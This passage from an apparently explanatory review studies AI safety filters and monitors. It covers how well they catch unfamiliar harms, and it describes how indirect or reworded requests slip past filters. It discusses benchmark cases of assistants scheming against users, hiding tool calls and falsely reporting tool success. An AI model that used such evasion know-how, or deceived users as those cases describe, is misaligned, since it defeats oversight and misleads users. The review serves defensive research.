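Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the threshold is 1. A familiar harmless conversation with a filter score of −3 and a distance of 60 gets a combined score of 0 and passes. An unfamiliar one with the same filter score and a distance of 90 gets 1.5, so the system flags it. The researchers chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on known harms. They could do this without looking at any held-out harm, as a real developer would have to.

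| Harm | Filter alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
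| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published average, which includes known harms, rises from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors. Almost all of the gain comes from harms the filter already caught fairly often. The three harms it nearly always missed stay below 10% with every combination.

Perplexity fails on tool calls because it is an average over the whole text. If a conversation has 200 tokens with a typical surprise of 2, and the false report raises five of them to 10, the average rises only to 2.2. Flattery runs through an entire reply, so it moves the average much further.

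To see why Mahalanobis distance helped with some kinds of harm more than others, the researchers plotted the activations of a larger filter, built on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones toward one end and unsafe ones toward the other. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell near that line and gained little. The tool-call conversations and insecure code fell far from it and had the largest relative gains, but from a starting point near zero. In that filter, recall on false tool reports rose from 0.6% to 3.6%.

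A developer could get a similar improvement without the detectors by accepting more false alarms. Letting the plain filter flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1% raised the published average from 38.8% to 44.1%, nearly as high as with both detectors at 1%. The detectors' advantage also depends on the false-alarm rate. Using both added only about two points at 0.5%, while Mahalanobis distance alone added twelve at 2%.

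### Ensembles and larger models

If several filters disagree about a conversation, it may be unlike anything they trained on. Feng and colleagues trained five filters on the same data and used the highest of the five scores. This did slightly worse than a single filter, averaging 29.5% on the held-out harms. The filters rarely disagreed because their scores were highly correlated. They had all learned from the same labels, and where those labels fit a wrong rule, all five probably learned it.

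Larger models generally did better. Among filters built on Qwen2.5, average recall on the held-out harms was 21.5% with 1.5 billion parameters, 24.0% with 7 billion and 28.5% with 32 billion. With both novelty detectors added, the smallest filter reached 29.9%, slightly more than the largest without them. The researchers consider this a strong argument for the detectors, because they need far less compute than a model twenty times the size.

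The results with Gemma 2 are less consistent. The filter alone rose from 21.4% with 2 billion parameters to 31.3% with 9 billion and 32.9% with 27 billion. With both detectors, however, the 27-billion-parameter system reached only 33.3%, compared with 39.2% for the 9-billion-parameter one. The researchers suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. All of these models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. But no filter in either family caught any insecure code by itself at any size, so there is no trend to extrapolate for that harm.

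### Do more varied bad examples help?

Developers train real filters on many more kinds of harm than MOOD's training set contains. To test whether variety alone would solve the problem, Feng and colleagues moved some of the held-out harms into the training data and measured recall on the rest.

Some improvement was bound to come from overlap between harms. For example, the two tool-call harms are similar, so training on either should help with the other. To separate this effect from any benefit of training on varied harms, the researchers compared two arrangements. In the "union", they trained six filters, each on the original data plus one of the other harms, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In "all-but-one", they trained a single filter on the original data plus all six other harms. Both arrangements use the same examples, so if the single filter does better,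 it must have learned something from the combination that it could not have learned from any one harm.

| Harm tested | Original data | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
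| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

For Gemma 2 9B, variety in the training data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls but made little difference for most other kinds of harm. It helped with scheming in all six models. It also helped with hidden tool calls in the three Gemma models, but the two larger Qwen models did worse on these with all-but-one than with the union. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

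The results don't establish why scheming gained most, but the conversations suggest a likely reason. The assistant writes its bad intentions in a scratchpad before replying, so a filter that has learned the general idea of an assistant working against its user can find that idea stated explicitly. Insecure code contains no such statement, so the filter has to detect the flaw in the code itself, and none of the other six harms trains it to do that.

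The results seem to support varied training data more strongly than the researchers suggest. The union of six filters has an unfair advantage, because filters that each flag 1% of familiar safe conversations could together flag up to 6%. The single filter stays at 1% and still has the higher average. It also gained about 20 points over the original filter, compared with 8 from the two novelty detectors. That gain may be inflated because the added data included close relatives of some test harms, but a real developer's collection often would too.

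In the radio and clothing data, training a detector on a narrow batch of bad examples could sharply lower its recall on other kinds. Training on shirts, for example, lowered recall on boots by 63 points. Adding a single harm to the safety filters' training data also sometimes lowered recall on another, but never by more than 13 points in any of the six models. Broad pretraining may explain the smaller drop, though the filters' original training data also contained many kinds of harm, which would have protected them too.

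### What the Swahili test measured

Adding twenty harmless Swahili samples cut the Mahalanobis system's false alarms on Swahili conversations from 98.4% to 7.6% without changing its recall on the English harms. The perplexity system, with no Swahili samples, flagged only 10.9% of those conversations. It also achieved most of the Mahalanobis system's gain in recall, so it looks like the better choice for a service whose users often send unfamiliar kinds of input.

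The repair worked because the researchers knew what the false alarms had in common. Real traffic contains many groups of unfamiliar but harmless conversations, some too small to notice. The twenty samples could also have taught the detector to treat Swahili as familiar, so it might no longer flag harmful conversations in Swahili. The benchmark doesn't test for this because it contains no such conversations.

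### Leaving out topics or whole datasets

Filters do better in other tests of this kind, mainly because the harms left out are more similar to those kept in training. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* reports results as F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Removing a topic from training raised the F1 score for violence from 98.7 to 100.0, left it at 98.9 for disinformation, and lowered it from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud. The score for copyright violations fell much further, from 87.3 to 62.2.

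All four topics consist of harmful requests from the same dataset. Requests to hurt someone and to defraud someone have much in common, but a request for the text of a novel has little in common with either. This fits the pattern in MOOD, where recall was highest on the harms most similar to the known ones.

The source of the examples can matter as much as their topic. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

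Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can do very well by recognizing the dataset, for example by treating anything formatted like an office email as safe. Fomin found that another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, using the activations. Reweighting the examples and other standard remedies didn't close the gap. A developer who tests a filter on a random tenth of its own data will therefore overestimate how well it handles even known kinds of harm when the prompts come from a new source.

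### New wordings of known harms

A filter can also miss a kind of harm it was trained on when someone describes it differently. Assistants trained to refuse have the same weakness. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* that GPT-4o refused all 100 of their harmful questions. But for 67 of those questions, at least one of about 1,000 plain paraphrases got a harmful answer.

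*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public filters on prompts from published datasets and on 145 newly written prompts. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. A version of IBM's Granite Guardian had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

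These accuracy figures include harmless prompts, which made up more than a third of the published set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts. A filter that flags very little scores well on harmless prompts, so it does worse on the new set even if it is equally good at spotting harm in both. Judging from the overall results, this would explain about 24 of the 26 points that Llama Guard 3 lost, but only about 3 of the 57 that Qwen3Guard lost. Qwen3Guard was therefore worse at spotting harm in the new prompts. It may have trained on the published prompts, as Young suggests without claiming proof, or it may depend on blunt wording. Many of the new prompts present the request as ordinary business, and an honest employee could have written some of them.

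*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* isolates the effect of wording by testing filters on 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions that ask for the same thing with different degrees of openness. Each filter's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Filter | Indirect wording | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
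| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

An experiment on Qwen3Guard's internal activations supports the view that the filter treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Researchers gave it indirectly worded harmful requests, most of which it normally missed, and shifted its activations by the average difference between its activations on indirect and blunt requests. This raised the share flagged from 26% to 100% without changing the text. A shift computed only from indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests raised the share to 96%.

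Retraining Qwen3Guard improved its recall on indirect harmful requests that an assistant had answered and that were not in the training data. Training on harmful requests in their original wording raised recall from 24% to 42%. Training on all three wordings of each request raised it to 98%, but the filter then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because all the indirectly worded requests in its training data were labeled unsafe. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings cut those false alarms to 1.1% and lowered recall to 89%.

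A popular remedy for false alarms is to add safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding 1,350 of them to the set with the original wordings reduced recall from 42% to 4%. Those safe prompts are mostly indirect, so the filter learned to treat indirect wording as safe. In both cases, the filter learned to associate a style with the only label it appeared under.

Reading an assistant's internal activations instead of its text does not remove the problem. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this in 15 models with reworded and reframed requests. One method, Latent Guard, compares a model's activations at the end of a request with the averages for harmful and for harmless requests. A simple classifier based on word counts ranked requests better than the original Latent Guard in every model. A detector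 using activations taken just before the reply did better, catching 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false alarm rate. But this advantage tracked the model's own decision to refuse, so the detector is least useful where the model is fully willing to answer.

### Filters that read a written policy

Some newer filters receive their rules as text along with each case, so a developer can cover a new harm by writing a sentence instead of collecting examples. Shieldstral, a small filter included in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), works this way. The researchers gave it a post and the full moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, then asked ten questions, one for each type of harm in the policy. If every answer scored below 0.5, the post counted as safe. Otherwise it got the label with the highest score.

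Such a filter still has to learn how to apply a policy, and it may rely on a fixed idea of harm instead. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a test for this in which the same image appears with two policies that require opposite verdicts. The filter gets credit only if both verdicts are correct, so a filter that ignores the policy always fails because it gives the same verdict twice. The benchmark also includes policy definitions that were absent from training.

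Filters that read a written policy have had mixed results. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports a four-billion-parameter filter that judges recorded agent behavior by rules the user supplies. It was 89.3% accurate on one benchmark and 71.8% on another. In the wording experiment, gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons over a written policy, depended least on wording and caught the most indirect requests. But it caught only 76% of the blunt requests, while the others each caught at least 94%.

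Feng and colleagues also gave a written set of principles to models trained only to follow general instructions, and had them score conversations from 0 to 100. Gemma 2 9B caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, five times as many as the trained filter, but only 50.1% of known harms and an average of 13.6% of the held-out ones. The other five models caught nothing. Because the models sometimes gave safe conversations very bad scores, keeping false alarms at 1% required a threshold so strict that almost no harmful conversation reached it. The models may therefore recognize more harm than their recall suggests, but their scores were too erratic to use at a low false alarm rate.

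A policy also has to cover the harm, at least in general terms. A rule against deceiving users would cover the false playlist report, but the filter would have to compare the assistant's cheerful message with the error above it and classify the mismatch as deception. This is harder than matching a post to a named category.

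## Safety filters trained only on acceptable text

While a filter that applies a written policy needs at least a loose description of each harm, a filter trained only on acceptable text needs none, but it is useful only if it flags harmful text as unusual without flagging most harmless text.

### Ten harmful examples in 2022

An early test came from Anthropic, where Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to recognize harmful requests using a model of helpful conversations alone. They recorded a language model's internal activations on ordinary requests for help and computed the average $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$. A new prompt with activations $x$ got the score

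$$(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)-(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The second is the same distance computed as if the features were uncorrelated. Subtracting the second term leaves mostly the part of the distance that comes from unusual combinations of features.

Without any harmful examples, the best AUROC was about 0.85, from a model with 52 billion parameters. Showing the detector ten harmful prompts raised this to 0.94. A model 4,000 times smaller reached 0.86 when its detector was also shown ten, so the examples helped at least as much as the extra size. However, they came from the same collection as the harmful test prompts, so the gain was measured only on familiar kinds of harm. The models are long obsolete, but the researchers' suggestion that the method might suit assistants with a narrow range of topics has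 held up well.

### How Trust The Typical works

*Trust The Typical*, which Ganguly and colleagues published in February 2026, is a much more elaborate version of the idea. Their method, T3, has five steps:

1. Collect about 40,000 harmless prompts from public instruction datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly.
2. Run each prompt through three text encoders. Each encoder turns a prompt into a point, with similar prompts close together.
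3. Around each harmless prompt, draw a ball that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbor among the other harmless prompts.
4. Take four measurements of each new prompt. The first two are whether it lies inside any of these balls and how many of them contain it. For the other two, draw a ball around the new prompt that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbor *among the prompts being tested*, and record whether any harmless training prompts lie inside it and what share of them do.
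5. Four measurements from three encoders make twelve numbers per prompt. Fit a model to the twelve numbers of harmless prompts, and flag any new prompt that fits it badly. The model is either a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, or the one-class support vector machine from the image experiments.

(The training data may not have been entirely clean. An appendix lists HH-RLHF among the sources, and the researchers say elsewhere that its "safe" replies contain a lot of toxic text.)

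The fourth step makes a tweet's score depend on what else is in the batch. Suppose that $k$ is 5 and someone tests thousands of hateful tweets at once. Each tweet's five nearest neighbors are other hateful tweets, so its ball is tiny and contains no harmless training prompts, which makes the tweet look suspicious. If one of those tweets instead arrives with 31 ordinary requests, its nearest neighbors are probably far away. Its ball is then large and may contain many harmless training prompts, which makes the tweet look normal.

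On four test sets, T3 had error rates of 0.1 to 1.6% with all four measurements, but 21 to 35% with only the two that ignore the rest of the batch. Real traffic contains few harmful prompts, so the higher figures may be a better guide to how T3 would perform in use. Ganguly and colleagues also ran T3 inside a text-generation server, in batches of 32, where it added at most 6% to the running time. They didn't report its accuracy in that setting.

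### What the error rates measure

Ganguly and colleagues define their main error rate as the false alarm rate at 95% recall, which would be a share of the harmless prompts, but the rates they report appear to be shares of the harmful prompts. On OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, they tested 600 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. T3's error rate was 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 but not a whole number out of 1,500. In another test, with 46 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, it was 4.35%, or 2 out of 46.

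So the published figures are probably the share of *harmful* prompts that T3 missed when it flagged 5% of harmless ones. Researchers in novelty detection commonly count the familiar class as "positive", and *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), for example, defines the measure that way. Lower is better on either reading, and the table gives the figures as published.

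| Test set | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-policy violations | 0.89% | 0.95% | 36.2% (CIDER, a novelty detector) |
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.5% | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 15.8% | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 20.8% | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| OR-Bench | 22.2% | 25.2% | 14.8% (Llama Guard 3 1B) |
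| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 67.0% | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3 1B, logit scores) |
| XSTest | 81.4% | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

T3 did extremely well on offensive tweets and code-policy violations, but badly on HarmBench and XSTest. The good results also depended on the encoder. In repeat toxicity tests with a four-billion-parameter encoder, the one-class version's error rate on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41.1%.

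Many of the filters compared with T3 had a disadvantage unrelated to how well they recognize harm. They answered only "safe" or "unsafe", so their threshold for flagging a prompt couldn't be adjusted. If such a filter catches 90% of harmful prompts, it can reach 95% recall only by flagging everything, for a false alarm rate of 100%. On the other reading of the measure, a filter that flags 6% of harmless prompts can get down to 5% only by flagging nothing, so it misses 100% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small filter with one billion parameters, had an error rate of 100% on HarmBench in this yes-or-no form. Its error rate fell to 36%, well below T3's, when the researchers used the probabilities (logits) behind its answers. They didn't do the same for WildGuard or the larger Llama Guard 4, so those filters' scores of 100% are weak evidence of how well they recognize harm.

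For the OR-Bench test, the researchers fitted a new detector to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, the kind that models tend to refuse by mistake, instead of using the detector trained on 40,000 general prompts. The result therefore shows what T3 can do once a developer has collected thousands of such prompts, not how often the general detector would block them. Llama Guard's lead may also be smaller than it looks. Its output was again a yes or no, and its AUROC implies that it flagged about 7% of harmless prompts, so it wasn't held to the same 5%.

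### Harm or a different source?

In most of these tests, the harmless prompts came from instruction datasets and the harmful ones from other sources. Tweets differ from Alpaca instructions in length, slang and punctuation, whether or not they are offensive. A detector could therefore do very well on OffensEval by learning to recognize tweets. Fomin successfully trained a classifier to recognize datasets, which suggests that such differences are easy to find.

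The language tests show the problem most clearly. T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic text in each of 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harm has the same geometric signature in all of them. But they describe the harmless training text as English and took the harmless test prompts from the same corpus, so a detector that flagged all Japanese text would score very well on the Japanese test. Feng and colleagues found that this kind of flagging can happen with Swahili.

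Something similar may explain T3's success against HILL, a method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 missed only 2 of 46 such prompts, but the harmless prompts used for comparison were ordinary ones from Dolly. Determining whether T3 was detecting the harm or the disguise would require harmless questions rewritten in the same way. In a test on the WildGuardMix collection, the researchers labeled harmless prompts with adversarial wording as harmful, so flagging them counted as correct.

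T3 did worse when the safe and harmful text came from the same collection. On HH-RLHF, where preferred replies counted as "safe" and rejected ones as "harmful", no method, including T3, did much better than guessing. This is weak evidence, because people can reject a reply for being unhelpful rather than harmful. OR-Bench is a fairer test, and T3's error rate there was 22 to 25%. Both tests were also harder in other ways, so the results are consistent with the idea that differences between sources helped T3 on other tests, but they don't establish it.

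A better experiment would put the same harmful and harmless content into two styles, one familiar from training and one not. With instructions as the familiar style and tweets as the unfamiliar one, the two explanations predict different results:

| Test case | If the detector recognizes harm | If it recognizes an unfamiliar source |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instruction | passes | passes |
| Harmful instruction | flagged | passes |
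| Harmless tweet | passes | flagged |
| Harmful tweet | flagged | flagged |

Most of the published tests compare cases like those in the top and bottom rows, where the predictions agree. Testing the cases in the middle rows would settle the question. Testing harmless tweets wouldn't require new data, since OffensEval includes tweets that annotators judged inoffensive.

HarmBench comes fairly close to the second row because many of its prompts are plain instructions to do something harmful. On the likelier reading of T3's error rate, T3 let most HarmBench prompts through. The simpler Mahalanobis detector did even worse on AdvBench, which also consists of short instructions. Its AUROC was 0.27, so it usually ranked a harmful request as more typical than a harmless one. These results favor the source explanation, although T3's much better score on AdvBench suggests that T3 also detects some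 differences in content.

### Unfamiliar harmless text

Evidence on the third row comes from a different detector, described in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, September 2026). It starts from a language model's activations at the end of the model's own reply. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations with as few features as possible, turns these into 16,384 features. In some models, only about a hundred of them are active at a time. Similar inputs tend to share active features (the "local sparsity" of the title), so a detector can ignore most of the others.

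The simpler of their two detectors sorts harmless examples into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps the features that are most often active in harmless data. It then finds the cluster center $\mu_c$ nearest to a new input's features $z$ and adds up the differences on the features it kept:

$$s(x)=\lVert m\odot(z-\mu_c)\rVert_1,$$

where $m$ is 1 for a feature the detector keeps and 0 for the rest. If the center has values 2, 0 and 1 on three such features and the input has 2, 3 and 0, the score is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4.

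The harmless data included the harmless parts of the benchmarks that supplied the harmful cases, so the detector was less able to succeed by recognizing the source. On the five models with at least eight billion parameters, it caught 26 to 68% of harmful cases at a 5% false alarm rate. A variant that learns which features to keep for each cluster caught 45 to 72%. A plain linear classifier that also trained on harmful examples caught 90 to 96%, but it had the advantage of being tested on kinds of harm included in its training data. Local sparsity added little on average. The detector and its variant had mean AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909 on these models, compared with 0.893 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

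Chen and colleagues then tested harmless text from two sources not used in training, the everyday passages in HellaSwag, a text-completion dataset, and the helpful conversations in HH-RLHF. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar harmless text, the simpler detector flagged between 12% and 92% of this new text, depending on the model. On three of the six models, including the new text lowered AUROC below 0.5, which means a random harmless example usually looked more unusual than a random harmful one.

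The researchers could fix this with a few labels. Harmful text and new harmless text gathered in different clusters. On every model, half of the harmful text fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless text fell into one to three others. They labeled 1% of each kind of text and used the labels to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. False alarms on the new text fell to 4.1% or less, and AUROC rose to at least 0.96. Even about ten labels for each kind raised AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89.

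After this repair, the detector no longer learns from acceptable text alone. One percent of the harmful data is about 3,000 examples, and they cover the same kinds of harm as the test. The harmless labels also came from the same two sources as the test, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a third source. Chen and colleagues don't recommend such detectors as replacements for filters trained on harmful examples. They warn that an operator annoyed by false alarms may loosen the threshold and miss more real harm.

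### Assistants with a narrow purpose

False alarms on unfamiliar topics stop being a problem when an assistant isn't supposed to discuss those topics. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, built a filter for this situation that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It uses two language models. The main model $L$ answers the user's prompt $x$. A small guide model $G$, trained only on text from the permitted domain, never sees the prompt and only estimates how probable the answer $y$ is as a piece of text from that domain. For an answer of $N$ tokens, the system accepts it if

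$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN.$$

Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times, and then declines to answer. Whatever the prompt, the probability that the whole system $M$ produces a particular answer $y$ satisfies

$$M(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\,T\,G(y).$$

To see why an attacker can't get around this, suppose that $k$ is 2, $T$ is 1 and $G$ gives each token of a ten-token, off-topic answer a probability of 0.01. If $L$ gives each token a probability of 0.1, the ratio is 10 per token, which is above the limit of $2^2=4$, so the system rejects the answer. A prompt that makes $L$ more likely to give the answer only raises the ratio. The system accepts the answer only if $L$ gives its tokens an average probability of at most 0.04, and then the chance of producing all ten tokens is at most $0.04^{10}$, or about one in $10^{14}$.

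For a medical assistant, Emde and colleagues trained a guide model with 184 million parameters on medical questions and answers. At the best threshold, the system rejected 99% of off-topic text and 1% of medical text. The off-topic text again came from a different dataset, but medical and off-topic answers also separated well when the main model wrote all of them, so the difference in source probably doesn't fully explain the result.

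Stricter guarantees reduced accuracy more. The main model alone scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. The score fell to 66.7% when the researchers required every off-topic text in their test set to have a probability of at most $10^{-5}$, and to 47.7% at $10^{-10}$. These limits apply to each text separately, and there are so many possible off-topic answers that the chance of producing *some* off-topic answer can be much higher.

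It also doesn't cover harm within the domain. Emde and colleagues expect that their guide model often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. "Take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" are both fluent medical English, but the second may be fatal. The guide also doesn't use the question, so it might accept "once a year" both as an answer to how often to file a tax return and as an answer to how often to shower.

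Acceptable text is compact enough to model when the developer can say in advance what belongs and can afford to refuse the rest. A math tutor is a good case. Ganguly and colleagues found that nearly every method they tried, including several that failed on toxic text, could separate math problems from philosophy or cooking. Refusing a recipe costs the tutor's developer almost nothing. (A student in distress may also write something off-topic, so even here a blanket refusal isn't always the right response.)

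A general assistant has no such boundary, because its users keep bringing new languages, tools and subjects. If harmful requests are rare, even a low false alarm rate can also block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose an assistant gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter matches T3's 2.0% on OffensEval. If that figure means 2% of harms missed at a 5% false alarm rate, the filter catches 980 harmful requests and blocks 49,950 harmless ones. If it means a 2% false alarm rate at 95% recall, the filter catches 950 and blocks 19,980. Either way, it blocks at least 20 harmless requests for every harmful one. That would be too many for a filter that refuses requests, but could be acceptable for one that picks which requests a slower, more accurate filter checks.

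## Training a model by penalizing its bad outputs

Filters sort text that already exists, but a developer can also use bad examples to train the assistant itself to produce such outputs less often. Because an assistant always produces something, making one output less likely makes others more likely. How much safer the assistant becomes depends on what replaces the penalized outputs.

### Where the probability goes

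Suppose a model gives one of three replies to a prompt. The first, with probability 0.5, is harmful and appears among the developer's bad examples. The second, with probability 0.3, is harmful in a way the examples don't cover. The third, with probability 0.2, is acceptable. If training removes the first reply and the other two keep their relative proportions, the probability of the second rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and that of the third to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Harmful replies fall from 80% to 60% of the total, but the harm missing from the examples becomes twice as common.

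Actual training doesn't keep the proportions. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score $z$, and converts the scores into probabilities $\pi$ using exponentials. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out how a penalty on token $y$ changes the scores:

$$\Delta z_y \propto -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto \pi_v\,\pi_y \ \text{ for every other token } v.$$

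If each of the three replies is a single token, the penalized harm's score changes by −0.25, the unseen harm's by +0.15 and the acceptable reply's by +0.10. The unseen harm's score rises more because it was already the likelier alternative, so its lead over the acceptable reply grows. If training continues in small steps until the penalized harm's probability falls to 10%, the unseen harm's rises to about 62% and the acceptable reply's to 28%. When the penalized harm reaches 1%, the other two are at about 82% and 17%, so the acceptable reply is less likely than before training.

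That calculation assumes the three scores change independently. In a real network, replies share internal features, so penalizing one also affects others like it. Suppose training removes the penalized harm and halves the weight of whichever reply resembles it. The acceptable reply ends up at 57% if the unseen harm resembles the penalized one, but the unseen harm ends up at 75% if the acceptable reply does.

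Something like the bad case happens in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and widens the gap in probability between the preferred one and the rejected one. The gap can widen while both become less likely. When the researchers trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out pairs whose two replies had very similar internal representations prevented this. Every DPO pair contains a preferred reply, so including good examples doesn't by itself ensure that the probability removed from bad ones goes to them.

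### Penalizing wrong answers in mathematics

Cheng cites three methods as evidence that penalties can do most of the work. One of them, Negative Sample Reinforcement, comes from Zhu and colleagues' work on mathematics. It minimizes the total probability that a model $\pi_\theta$ gives to wrong answers, averaged over problems $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

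The researchers had a model attempt each of 7,500 problems eight times, checked the answers automatically, and trained it only on the wrong attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that both reward right answers and penalize wrong ones.

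| Training | MATH, solved in 1 try | MATH, solved in 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Penalties alone came within a point of PPO on the first try at MATH, and the model still found as many solutions in 256 tries as before. Rewards alone concentrated the model's probability on solutions it already favored, so it solved fewer problems given many tries. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 53.3% against 46.7% is a difference of two.)

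The method uses no correct solutions as targets and no reference model, but it does need a capable starting model. Before training, the model could already solve nearly all the MATH problems at least once in 256 tries, so penalizing wrong solutions could shift probability toward correct ones. The checker also requires the right answer to each problem, which is a form of good data. Performance declined noticeably when training with penalties alone ran for hundreds of steps. Adding rewards for correct answers, at a tenth of the weight of the penalties, avoided the decline.

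Safety training usually has no such checker. In mathematics, when a penalty moves probability to another wrong answer, the model produces that answer more often, the checker marks it wrong, and training then penalizes that answer too. This can continue until only correct answers are left to gain probability. With a fixed list of harms, training never penalizes the unseen harm at 0.6, however often the model produces it.

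A developer can use a safety filter to identify bad outputs, as the Qwen Team did with Qwen3Guard, but the training won't penalize harmful outputs that the filter misses. If the training also rewards every output that passes the filter, it gives those harmful outputs the same reward as good ones.

Even a perfect checker can only penalize what the model produces during training. If a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 times, the chance that eight samples include it is about 0.08%. Penalties also have little effect on tokens the model is almost certain to produce, because a penalty lowers a token's score in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Zhu and colleagues count this as a strength because it keeps penalties from erasing basic grammar, but it would be a weakness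 if the near-certain token began a harmful reply.

### Penalizing a fixed set of texts

In unlearning, developers usually have a fixed list of texts, such as private information, that they try to remove from a trained model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to make those texts less likely. It has no stopping point, and the model soon produces gibberish.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, slowed this down. They took DPO's objective and dropped the preferred reply, which leaves

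$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $y$ is a text to forget, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a constant. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With $\beta=1$, the weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as it was. In the example with three replies, the weight would change how fast the probabilities move but not the values they move toward.

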